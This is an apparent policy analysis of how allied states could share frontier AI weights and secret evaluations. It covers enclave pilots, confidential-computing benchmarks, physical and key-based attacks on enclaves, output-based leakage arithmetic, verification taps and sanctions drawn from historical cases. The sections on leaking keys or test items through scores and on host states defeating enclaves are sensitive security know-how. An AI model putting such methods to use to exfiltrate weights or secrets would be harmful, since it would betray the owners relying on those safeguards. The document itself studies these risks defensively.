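OpenMined, which develops privacy software, and staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute ran the nearest thing to a real trial of joint work. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it as the first practical test, to their knowledge, of H100 enclaves for evaluating AI across two organisations. They ran the enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using the old open model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's secret tests.

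Each side also prepared a fake version of its material in the same format. A researcher could use the fakes to write the evaluation code, then submit it with rules on inputs, outputs and running conditions. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code without seeing each other's material. The enclave then ran the job and returned the results to the researcher who had started it.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call. Moving the files, running the code and delivering the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent nearly all of the time writing the job and agreeing to it, even though this was an easy case with a tiny dataset and no real secrets at stake. At that rate, a team that wanted to run twenty different experiments a day would need about nine hours to write and agree to them. A club could save time by approving one program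 with a few adjustable settings, if members also agree on which settings are safe.

The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it. It didn't test a leading model, a large dataset or a cluster of enclaves, where the timing of messages between chips might leak information. The outside researcher could see the model's full architecture, which did no harm with GPT-2 but would matter with an unreleased model. Working together also revealed a lot of technical detail, and participants asked for something simpler, like the padlock icon in a web browser.

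### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system much like the three-member project. An auditor and a model owner each load encrypted material into an enclave, where the test code runs in a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the enclave's program. The enclave outputs one overall result, with a signed record linking it to the exact model, code and data used. Anyone who later uses the model in another enclave can check that it is the same model that was tested.

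The team tested it with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The enclaves had no accelerators, so the model ran on ordinary processors, and it was compressed to fit in memory. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. Speed is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

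| | Processor with enclave | Processor without enclave | Accelerator without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge answers correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these prices, the enclave is about 48 times as expensive as the accelerator. The paper's figure of 21.7 is the ratio for the processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from not using an accelerator. The enclave itself slowed the model by only about a tenth, but the cost per token roughly doubled because the team had to rent a larger machine.

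The enclave had little to do with the lower scores either, since the model scored about the same on the unprotected processor. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the compressed model and the smaller amount of text it could take in at once. This is a problem for a club because a member might test a compressed model and then use the full one. The prototype's design lets an enclave compress the model and sign a record that the compressed version came from the original, but this record doesn't show that the two behave alike.

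Members who distrust one manufacturer can repeat a test on enclaves of several designs. Schnabl and colleagues note that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose each of two designs has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the other. If members accept only a result that both designs confirm, an attacker has to break both to fake it, which has a 0.25% chance of happening. But an attacker can steal the weights by breaking either one, and the chance of that is 9.75%. A club that wants variety to protect its secrets should therefore run different models on different designs, rather than the same weights on all of them.

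### Speed and use in 2026

Schnabl and colleagues expected accelerators with enclave support to reduce the overhead to perhaps fivefold. The overhead measured in 2026 was far lower.

| Source | Accelerators | Loss of speed when running models |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Blackwell B300 | 1% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Blackwell B200 | About 1% to 3% if set up well, 30% to 40% if not |
| Yin and Wang | Blackwell B300 | 13% to 27% before adjustments |

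In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran each job with and without protection on the same machine. They traced the slowdown to communication, because each instruction sent to an accelerator takes about 12 millionths of a second longer when encrypted. Software that sends thousands of small instructions slows down a lot, but bundling them avoids most of the delay. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost performance in one test by changing a single setting. They also cut the time to load a large model from 287 seconds to about 8, though most of their B300 figures come from single runs.

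The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. A job that takes 100 hours unprotected would take about 103 hours at a 3% loss and 137 at a 27% loss, and much of that difference depends on the host's software. A club should ask for a timed trial of its own workload, especially because everyone who published these figures works for a company in the confidential computing business.

Companies have begun to rely on secure enclaves to protect important models and data. NVIDIA says its enclaves will help Apple extend Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple's devices, to Google's data centres. This resembles the three-member project, because Google would host the machines without being able to read the users' data. NVIDIA also reports that Dell and SpaceXAI use enclaves to protect model weights on customers' premises, and IT-Online describes a similar plan for Google's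 Gemini models.

On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets leading developers run models on dedicated servers that someone else owns, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). A club that wants to place weights on a partner's servers without giving the partner access to them can now buy much of what it needs. These deployments are good evidence that enclaves are practical, but weaker evidence that they are secure.

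### Why large-scale training is different

Current enclaves can run and test models, including large ones, and can handle some training on a single machine. Asad and Grunseid trained models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters on eight accelerators and found that the enclave reduced training speed by roughly 10% to 13%. When they used a faster, less precise number format, each step took 24% longer than it did outside the enclave. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data, is therefore realistic inside an enclave if it fits on one machine.

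Training a leading model from scratch takes many machines whose accelerators constantly exchange results. Accelerators normally send data straight to the network, but Asad and Grunseid explain that Blackwell's enclave mode blocks this, so the data must pass through the processor at each end. Yin and Wang measured about 510 gigabytes a second between two linked accelerators inside an enclave, but only 11 or 12 between an accelerator and its processor. Neither team measured training across several machines, but the slower path would probably leave expensive chips idle much of the time.

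NVIDIA's Vera Rubin raises the limit on enclave size from one machine to one rack, and the company says it protects training data as well as models in use. A new standard called TDISP would let accelerators and network cards exchange data directly within the protected area, but the systems Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it. Until somebody demonstrates a training run across many racks, a club should plan to do its large-scale training at one very secure site and use enclaves for testing, fine-tuning and running the finished model.

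Even small-scale training produces a new set of weights, which is far too large for anyone to inspect, whereas a test can produce a single number. The weights may also have memorised some of the data, so they should leave the enclave only if encrypted. The members need to agree before training starts on who may decrypt them.

### What a working enclave cannot protect

An enclave can leak secrets through the answers it returns, even if nobody breaks the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users may still extract parts of a model by asking it carefully chosen questions. A partner can also train an imitation model on the answers, just as it could if the original ran on the owner's premises.

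Attestation identifies the approved code but doesn't show that the members were right to approve it. If they overlook a line that copies every test question to an outside address, the enclave will run that line and attestation will still succeed. The fingerprint may also leave something out. For example, if a program has a setting that records every question and the fingerprint doesn't cover that setting, the host could turn recording on without changing the fingerprint. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized gaps of this kind in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system.

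Such mistakes are more likely in research than in routine use, because researchers keep changing their code and want to see why it failed. Asad and Grunseid note that enclave mode deliberately disables the usual tools for monitoring an accelerator, since these could reveal protected data. Researchers will then ask for more detailed logs, and each extra log is another way for secrets to leak. Members should review changes to the logs as carefully as changes to the program.

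The host can also see, from outside the enclave, when data moves and how much, which may let it estimate the size of a model or the length of a test. It can run other enclaves on the rest of its machines, or use those machines without enclaves. An attestation covers only one enclave, so a club that lends chips to a partner for a particular purpose can't use it alone to check what the rest of the chips are doing.

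An enclave also doesn't protect the training methods that researchers remember. The club could let visitors submit experiments without explaining the method behind them, but it would lose much of the benefit of working with the visitors.

### Reviewing outputs and limiting their rate

A club can limit the damage from bad code by allowing very little to leave. In the three-member project, the score is a whole number from 0 to 500, so it carries at most

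log₂(501) ≈ 9 bits

The compressed Llama model has about 32 billion bits of weights, so a dishonest program would need more than three billion runs to leak them through its scores. It would need only 29 runs to leak a 256-bit decryption key. The host already has the encrypted weights, so a data owner working with the host would need only the key to read them. The test code should therefore have no access to the keys, and members should limit the number of runs as well as the size of each result.

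They also have to review results together. Suppose the model gets 312 of the 500 questions right, and a second test without question 17 gives 311 out of 499. If its answers are consistent, the data owner now knows that the model got question 17 right, although the weights owner agreed to reveal only totals. Keeping the set of questions fixed, or requiring a minimum difference between one set and the next, makes it harder to work out individual results this way.

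Many projects need written answers, which can't be reduced to a score. Both owners can have reviewers read the answers before release. Reviewers can catch a test question quoted in full but probably won't notice information hidden in the choice of words, and each reviewer is another person who knows the secrets. Human review suits a few hundred answers from a sensitive experiment much better than a model in daily use.

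For daily use, the club can cap how fast data leaves the site. Gloria Z notes that a network cable's capacity physically limits what can pass through it, even if the security software fails. Asad and Grunseid's eight-accelerator server produced about 2,500 tokens a second under moderate load, or roughly 10 kilobytes of text per second. With a cap at that rate, copying a hypothetical one-terabyte model would take more than three years, by which time it would be of little use to a rival. The cap has to apply to the site as a whole, because an attacker who controlled a hundred machines, each with its own connection at this rate, could copy the model in under twelve days.

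The same cap does little to stop a partner from collecting answers to train an imitation model, because a server running at 2,500 tokens a second can produce more than 200 million tokens a day. The club needs a much lower quota for each partner, based on what that partner's project requires. A team that reads its results by hand might need a few thousand answers a week. If it asks for a million, the weights owner should find out why before raising the limit.

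## Judging whether an enclave can be trusted on a partner's soil

Manufacturers design commercial enclaves mainly to stop remote attackers and curious staff at a cloud company. A partner state that hosts the machines is a more dangerous opponent, because it controls the building, has as much time as it likes and can assign expert engineers. As Cankaya warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, the state can also rehearse an attack in secret on identical machines and touch the club's machines only once the attack works reliably.

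Research published in 2025 showed that people with physical access can defeat leading enclaves. AMD and Intel, the two big makers of server processors, both responded on 28 October that such attacks fall outside what their products guarantee. AMD adds in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to provide a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats a position it had already taken on similar work. Harack and colleagues point out that NVIDIA did not intend the enclave mode on its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Newer chips may come with wider guarantees, so a club should ask its supplier for a written answer about the exact model it plans to use.

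The companies' position makes sense for their usual customers. A bank that rents a server can rely on locked cages, cameras and the cloud company's fear of losing business. These don't help a club if the government that controls the building is the attacker. An enclave on a partner's soil still does a good deal to protect the weights from hackers and from the partner's careless or dishonest junior staff, but much less to stop the host state from deliberately transferring them.

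### Trusting the people who made the chip

A host may be able to get the weights without opening the machine. The owner of the weights relies on an attestation, which is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's signing keys. Gloria Z notes that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce a valid attestation for any program without having the chip. The owner would then send its weights to an ordinary computer, believing it to be an approved enclave.

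In a club of allies, this danger is greater for some members than for others. An American developer that places its weights in Japan on NVIDIA chips has little reason to fear that NVIDIA will help the Japanese government steal them. A Japanese laboratory that sends secret test questions to an enclave in the United States is more exposed, because the host and the manufacturer answer to the same government. If the laboratory asks for extra protection, the other members shouldn't take the request as an insult.

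The laboratory can't confirm that the enclave is trustworthy by inspecting the chip. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip, spread over dozens of layers, without destroying it. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding no problem in one chip is little evidence that another is sound.

Destroying a random sample of chips helps only if the cheating requires many altered chips. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and inspectors take apart 300. If 1% of the chips are altered, the inspectors have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If the thief needs only a single altered chip to gain access, the inspectors have a 3% chance of picking it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a price of $30,000 for an H100. At that price, destroying 300 chips would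 cost $9 million before any laboratory work.

Inspectors might also fail to recognise an altered chip when they see it. Cankaya cites researchers who hid sabotage in a chip without adding any circuits or changing its layout. Inspectors could instead watch the chips being made, but the leading designers and factories would resist, because a visit could reveal secrets that partly account for their lead over competitors. Older and simpler chips are easier to image, but too slow to run large AI models. Most remedies therefore rely on trusting a building, a guard or a simpler device instead of the AI chip.

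### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the ways of checking another state's AI computing into six layers. Each layer could in principle be enough on its own, and using several protects against the failure of any one.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip records or restricts what it runs | Gives the most exact picture | Existing features are probably breakable |
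| Network taps | Separate devices copy traffic between chips for comparison with what the host declared | Can fit existing machines | The best versions need redesigned network parts |
| Physical sensors | Meters compare, for example, power use with declared work | Can fit existing machines | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Need little preparation | Depend on how many people know and whom they are loyal to |
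| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Simple and familiar | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations | May work without the host's help | Other members can't easily check the findings |

They give no dates for the layers. The three that depend on people could start soonest. A determined state could probably get around the technical ones until research makes substantial progress.

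Baker and colleagues doubt the security of existing chips partly because of the chips' record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. A high count can also mean that people are looking hard for flaws, which is healthy. The greater worry is that manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, about as many data-centre chips as NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. They acknowledge that existing features may prove secure enough.

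The layers can support one another, because breaking an enclave takes engineers and any of them might talk. Large AI projects also involve many people. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254. But stealing a finished model might take only a few carefully vetted officers, so whistleblowers are more likely to expose a big secret training project than a single theft.

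A club should also be careful about borrowing this scheme because it is meant for verifying treaties. A treaty inspector can demand that a forbidden training run stop, but a club can't take back stolen weights. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence therefore mainly deter theft, and the club needs another way to prevent it.

### Keeping the machines out of the partner's hands

The most reliable way to prevent a physical attack by the partner is to keep the machines in the owner's country and let the partner use them over a network. The club can do this today with ordinary data centres. But the partner then depends on the owner's government, which can cut off access overnight, as Washington did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The partner also has to send its questions and data abroad, where the owner's country has physical access to the machines. An enclave is still worth having,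 but it now protects the partner's data, and the partner has the same doubts about it that the owner would have had if the machines were on the partner's soil.

If neither side will trust a data centre on the other's soil, they can use one in a third country. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides inspect and guard, so that nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory if someone attacked the building. In a club, a member with no stake in the project could host the data centre.

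Harack and colleagues think construction of a neutral site could start immediately, but that securing it raises problems with no publicly known robust solution. They call its feasibility a major open question for the whole field. A neutral site would also hold several members' secrets in one place, so a break-in there would count as a shared flaw. For the next few years, a club might reasonably use one for a small job, such as testing a model against secret questions. Building its main computing centre this way would be rash until a small site has withstood serious attempts to break in.

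### Guarding machines on the partner's soil

If a partner, such as an armed force, needs the machines on its own soil, the owner can help guard them. Tamper-resistant equipment makes interference slow and expensive, and tamper-evident equipment makes it hard to hide.

Harack and colleagues propose keeping inspectors on site for much of the installation and bringing them back for repairs, random checks and short-notice visits. Between visits, cameras and sensors would monitor the machines, which would also answer coded queries every few seconds so that an interruption shows up quickly. The host has little reason to object to most of these measures, because a well-placed camera can detect someone opening a cabinet without revealing what the chips are calculating.

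But repairs require opening the sealed cabinets, about once a week if a site has 1,000 accelerators and 5% need replacing each year (invented figures). The owner can either station an inspector there permanently or lose computing power by leaving failed chips in place until the next visit.

The more serious weakness is that evidence of tampering can arrive too late. A broken seal doesn't help if the weights are gone before an inspector sees it. The enclosure should therefore erase its keys as soon as it detects an intrusion. But a false alarm would then stop the partner's work, and few armed forces will want a foreign device in the building that can do this. Cankaya also doubts that seals and sensors alone will give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever, and would keep the machines under continuous physical watch.

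Harack and colleagues propose a more speculative arrangement for armed forces that won't reveal where their computers are. Inspectors would check a small data centre built into a shipping container, and the host would take it to a secret location. If the container stopped answering queries, the host would have to bring it back for inspection. This might reassure a treaty partner that the host was following rules about its own models, but it would be a poor way to protect someone else's weights, because the host would hold them in a place that nobody else could reach.

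### Checking the work with separate machines

Harack and colleagues describe two approaches to what they call verifiable confidential computing, in which a host keeps its work private but can later prove exactly what it did. In both, the host's machines produce cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that commit the host to a record without revealing it. The host later submits the records to a neutral data centre, where an approved program confirms that they match the codes, checks them against the rules, and reveals only the result to outsiders.

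One approach uses the AI chips' own enclave features to produce the codes. Some leading chips already have these features, so the club could introduce this approach quickly, but all the doubts about chips described above apply to it. Adding better features would take several years, because factories have to make the new chips and owners have to install enough of them.

The other approach puts simpler devices in the network that make codes from the traffic. Both sides can inspect these devices or build them together, perhaps within several months of focused work. It is still unknown how expensive and difficult they would be to install on a large scale. Harack and colleagues expect that serious work would have to start at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale verification. They see value in running both approaches at once, since a cheat would have to defeat two independent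 kinds of hardware. Neither approach works well for models that use the internet while running, because a model can send information out through an outside tool.

In a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, Cankaya develops the network approach so that the two sides never need to trust the same chip. A simple glass splitter copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of machines. The verifier's device hashes the copy and sends out only the hashes. The host receives the same outgoing signal and recalculates the hashes, so it can tell if the device sends anything else.

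The host keeps the full records, and the verifier later picks some at random to go into a sealed room. The room has at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set reruns the recorded work, and a result leaves the room only if all the sets get the same one. The heavy calculation can run on a chip that nobody trusts. A small trusted computer gives that chip the inputs but not the answer the host claimed, so the chip can't produce a matching answer without doing the work.

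If 0.1% of the host's records are false, a verifier who checks 3,000 records at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, whether the host has produced a million records or a billion.

Cankaya wants a system that the parties could install in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the computers it monitors and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built the complete system, and some parts do not exist yet, including a suitable device for removing hidden signals from the traffic. It is also unclear how to install and power the equipment securely, or how to tell cheating from a technical fault. Cankaya calls the draft's account of possible attacks under-developed and asks security experts to correct it.

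The design would give a club a good way to catch a host that smuggles weights out slowly inside ordinary answers. Suppose the model is one terabyte and the host can hide a kilobyte in each answer. The host would need a billion answers to smuggle out the whole model, and a verifier that checked one in a million would examine about 1,000 of them.

A decryption key is much harder to protect because it fits in a single answer. It could also leak through hidden radio or electrical signals, which Cankaya thinks added shielding and jamming could keep below kilobits per second but not eliminate. At one kilobit per second, sending the one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but sending a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second. The owner should therefore deliver the encrypted weights straight into the guarded area, so that the host has no copy to unlock with a stolen key. Harack and colleagues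 suggest carrying encrypted files and their keys to an isolated site in separate deliveries.

A bigger mismatch with a club's needs is that the MIRI design assumes the host owns the secrets and the verifier is likely to steal them, so it leaves the readable records with the host. An owner can use the design to check whether a partner used a model as agreed, but the club would still need an enclave and guards to hide the model from that partner. Taps are most useful with a partner that the club already trusts to hold the weights but not to keep to the permitted uses.

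### Hardware built for security

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in or around a chip that let an outside party check or restrict its use. Under licensing, for example, a chip works at full speed only while it has a valid signed licence, which the owner can refuse to renew. Intel has used licences to unlock features in some processors. The members could share the power to issue licences under a voting rule, so that no single government could switch off a partner's machines. If the rule required unanimity, however, any member could switch them off by withholding its vote. Licences also can't recover a model that the host has already copied to other chips.

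To protect the weights themselves, the club would need better security in the chip. Experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues often recommended a separate area of the chip used only for security, because a small, simple part is easier to protect and test. NVIDIA's leading chips did not have one. The designs could also be public. Gloria Z points to projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for security components, and notes that some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already contain open designs. Inspectors can compare a chip with its published design, though publication doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

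Research on secure hardware for verification is also short of money. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one prominent proposal, which would put each AI chip behind a secure device that checks its work. They expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2025. Together, these sums would buy a few hundred H100s. A club whose members spend billions on computing could speed up this work considerably by funding it.

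The next table compares the remedies as ways of keeping one member's weights from another member that wants to run them.

| Remedy | Protection against the host state | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting in the owner's country | Strong, because the partner never has the machines | The partner's independence | Available now |
| Neutral data centre | Potentially strong | A new site with joint staff | Construction could start now, but its security is unproven |
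| Joint guarding and tamper-evident enclosures | Moderate, and better if intrusion erases the keys | Permanent staff and slower repairs | Guards and cameras now, reliable enclosures later |
| Network taps and recomputation | Good against slow theft over the network, weak against physical theft | Cankaya's target is under 10% of hardware cost | Devices perhaps within months, a full system probably years away |
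| Purpose-built security hardware | Potentially strong | New designs and replacement chips | Several years |

### Whether commercial demand will be enough

Gloria Z, writing during a fellowship at MIRI, is much more hopeful about enclaves than Cankaya. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and others sell or are developing AI services that they promise will keep users' data hidden from the company. A user's device checks that promise much as an auditor would check a partner's enclave, so companies have a commercial reason to solve many of the club's problems. On this view, most known weaknesses can be fixed, and public designs will gradually make the hardware easier to check.

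Cankaya wants researchers to give very low priority to building AI chips that rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build inspection electronics that both sides could trust. According to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips, and AI accelerators are vastly more complicated than those. Baker and colleagues take a middle position, in which states could begin with the methods that are ready and bring in better chips later.

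The replies from Intel and AMD support the sceptics on physical attacks. Both companies knew about these attacks and had customers who cared about secrecy, but still excluded them from their guarantees. Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little by making its product robust against extreme adversaries. Gloria Z considers trust in manufacturers' keys the biggest open question, and manufacturers also have little reason to give up that trust.

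But AI developers now want to run their most valuable models on servers that other companies own, and they might pay for chips that resist physical attacks because they have more to lose from one than a bank has. A club of allies also needs less than Cankaya's rival superpowers do, because its members may already trust the same manufacturer. Commercial demand will probably lead manufacturers to fix many software flaws and may lead them to improve physical protection, but a club that has to place weights abroad in 2027 can't rely on those improvements. It should reconsider once a manufacturer's written guarantee covers attacks by the host and outside specialists have tried hard to break the product.

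### Matching the host to the asset

How much protection is worth buying depends on how much damage a leak would do. Suppose a host has a 5% chance each year of getting the weights out of a commercial enclave, and joint guarding cuts this to 1% at a cost of 3 units a year (all invented numbers). For a current model whose loss would do 120 units of damage, guarding prevents an expected 4.8 units of damage a year, more than it costs. For an old model whose loss would do 12 units, it prevents only 0.48 units a year, so the same guarding isn't worth buying.

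Guarding may not be enough with a less trustworthy host. If it cut the yearly chance from 30% to 10%, the expected loss on the current model would still be 12 units. The guards add another 3 units, so the club should agree to local hosting only if it brings at least 15 units a year more than letting the partner use the model over a network.

The table sorts hosts by what the audits found. A strong host has good security and a legal system that punishes leakers and restrains the government from seizing the material. An uncertain host has good security, but its government could order access or the auditors were unable to see everything. A weak host has failed an important part of the audit or has an obvious motive to copy the material. A change of government can turn a strong host into an uncertain one while the machines are still there, so the agreement should let the owner erase the keys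 remotely and remove the equipment.

| Host | Older model or short-lived data | Weights of a current model | Weights of an unreleased or especially dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Commercial enclave on the host's soil, with the host's own guards | Enclave on the host's soil with joint guarding and automatic key erasure | Owner's country, or a neutral site once one has passed hard tests |
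| Uncertain | Enclave on the host's soil with tamper-evident enclosures and surprise visits | Owner's country, with use over a network | Owner's country, with supervised testing only |
| Weak | Owner's country, with use over a network and a low quota | Owner's country, through a product with a narrow purpose | No access |

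## Making sanctions for leakage credible

Guards and enclaves make it harder for a partner to leak. Sanctions can make leaking unprofitable, which matters most for material the partner can already read, such as weights on its own premises or the training methods its staff have learned. A member gains nothing by deliberately leaking if

d × c × S ≥ G

Here d is the chance that the club detects the leak and traces it to that member, c is the chance that the club then acts, S is what the member loses from the penalty, and G is what the member gains from the leak.

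In an example with invented numbers, membership is worth 5 units a year, and the member values each future year at 0.9 times the year before. Expulsion then costs it

5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 45

Suppose G is 10 and d is 0.3. If the club expels nine in ten proven leakers, so that c is 0.9, the expected penalty is 12.15, which exceeds G, and leaking isn't worthwhile. If it expels only half of them, the expected penalty falls to 6.75 and leaking becomes worthwhile. The break-even value of c is about 0.74, so a club that forgave one in three proven leakers would not deter leaking.

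S depends on how much the member values membership. If open models improved until membership was worth only 3 units a year, an expelled member would lose 27 units, and even c = 0.9 would give an expected penalty of only 7.3. A government that expects to lose power soon may also care less about future years. If it valued each year at 0.8 times the one before, it would lose 20 units from expulsion instead of 45.

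Penalties for leaks do much less to discourage carelessness. Suppose a member saves 1 unit a year by neglecting its security, which raises its leak risk from 0.5% to 2%. With c at 0.9, the threat of expulsion adds only 0.18 units to its expected losses (1.5% of 12.15), which is less than it saves. The club should therefore penalise the neglect itself. If a yearly audit has a 30% chance of finding the neglect and the club acts nine times in ten, a fine of 4 units is enough to deter it.

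### From withdrawn keys to expulsion

The table lists the main penalties in rising order of severity.

| Penalty | Who has to agree | Cost to the punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn keys or accounts | The host or the owner of the material | Interrupted joint work |
| Suspension from an access tier | The members that supply that tier | The partner's contribution while it is suspended |
| Fines and trade bans on firms | A government with power over the firm or its market | Harm to the firm's customers and suppliers at home |
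| Expulsion | The other members, under the club's voting rule | All the partner's future contributions |

A host can withdraw a key within hours and return it if its suspicion proves wrong, so the host needs little evidence to act. Anthropic's removal of SK Telecom was a penalty of this kind. Suspension lasts longer and should end only when the partner passes a new audit.

A club has no courts, so it depends on governments to fine companies, ban their products or imprison their staff. That works badly when the government owns the company or wants to protect it.

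Expulsion is the harshest sanction for a leak, but it also ends the club's influence over the leaker. An expelled member still knows the training methods, may still hold weights, and no longer risks its membership by passing them on. A long suspension with a clear way back may therefore protect the remaining secrets better, unless the member seems likely to leak again whatever the club does.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the American response

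During the Cold War, an informal club of Western allies and Japan called CoCom restricted exports of advanced technology to the Communist bloc. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company about half owned by Toshiba Corporation, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four propeller-cutting machines that could help make submarines quieter and so harder to track. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls.

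CoCom banned such exports if a machine had three or more independent axes of movement. The four machines each had nine, but the companies told their governments that they were selling equipment for a simpler, two-axis model. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts the price of the four at $17.4 million. Toshiba Machine later sold four smaller ones for another $10.7 million. The leak was deliberate. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a law firm's investigation found that Toshiba Machine's top managers had authorised the sales.

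The sales became public only in April 1987. The next month, Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, a ban that King's College London values at more than $100 million. A Tokyo court fined the company $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager, but *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) reports that some other employees escaped prosecution because the police had let the time limit expire.

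CoCom had no penalties for members that broke its rules, so the United States considered its own. In June 1987 the Senate approved a ban of two to five years on imports from both companies and their parents and subsidiaries. AT&T, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other American companies lobbied against it because they relied on Toshiba's products. The Reagan administration also objected, warning that allies might retaliate or become less willing to take part in CoCom.

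The law that Congress passed in 1988 was narrower. For three years, it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, but barred their parent companies only from American government contracts, with some exceptions. This put most of the burden on the companies that had made the sales and spared American customers. Toshiba Corporation sold so much in the United States that the harsher penalty would have been too expensive for the country to impose.

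Japan's export ban alone cost Toshiba Machine more than three times the roughly $28 million it charged for the eight machines. A company that expected this penalty and thought d × c was above 28% should have refused the deal, even if the whole price had been profit. Toshiba Machine probably thought d × c was much lower, or didn't expect so large a penalty. Wrubel notes that the United States had overlooked its allies' earlier evasions to avoid straining CoCom. When governments create a penalty after a leak, it can deter only later leakers.

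The scandal did change the law. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and planned to double its inspectors, and Norway proposed to extend its time limit for prosecution from two years to ten. Some Japanese companies began checking themselves for violations. The effect on leakage is less clear. A Norwegian police report named companies in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain as suspects in similar sales, but every government involved except West Germany's ignored Norway's requests for help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, which left little time to see whether the stricter laws worked.

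### Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme in July 2019 to prevent a leak. Turkey had bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system, and Washington feared that the system would help Russia collect information about the aircraft.

Turkey had a lot to lose from removal. It had joined the F-35 programme in 2002 and planned to buy up to 100 aircraft, and its companies made more than 900 parts (Newdick, 2026, *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*). Congress then banned any transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it has the S-400, and in December 2020 Washington imposed separate sanctions for buying the system. The removal also burdened the remaining partners, because Turkish companies did 6% to 7% of the programme's industrial work. The Pentagon had to find other suppliers and did not phase out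 most of the Turkish contracts until 2022.

The threat of removal did not stop Turkey from buying the S-400, and the removal itself did not quickly change Turkey's mind. The last parts of a second S-400 battery arrived in September 2019, two months after the removal. Turkey later ordered Eurofighter aircraft and continued developing its own fighter. But the removal kept the F-35s and the S-400s apart. *US Reaffirms Conditions for Turkey's F-35 Jet Transfer* (Manuel, 2026) reports that six jets built for Turkey were still in American storage in October 2026.

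Turkey may soon meet the American condition. On 1 December 2026 President Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to get rid of the S-400s and would receive F-35s. Newdick reports that Turkey's defence minister wants to settle the matter before 2027. But as of 3 December, nobody had announced who would take the systems or when, and the State Department said Turkey was still ineligible.

If Turkey does give up its S-400s, the long penalty will be one reason, because it offered a definite way back. Turkey has also had trouble replacing the F-35 and found an American president eager to sell. Pamuk and Hayatsever (2026), in *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*, reported Trump's July promise to lift the 2020 sanctions, made well before any agreement on the S-400s. A partner that hears such promises may decide to wait for better terms instead of complying.

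### Penalties for chip smuggling in 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence of what happens when governments punish diversion comes from American export controls on AI chips, although these aren't a club's rules. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the 12 months to May 2026 for illegal transfers of chip technology to China.

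| Date | Case | Penalty or status |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Cadence Design Systems, for chip design technology transferred to a Chinese university | $95 million, in a settlement that included a plea agreement |
| December 2025 | A network that moved or tried to move more than $160 million of Nvidia chips | A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty |
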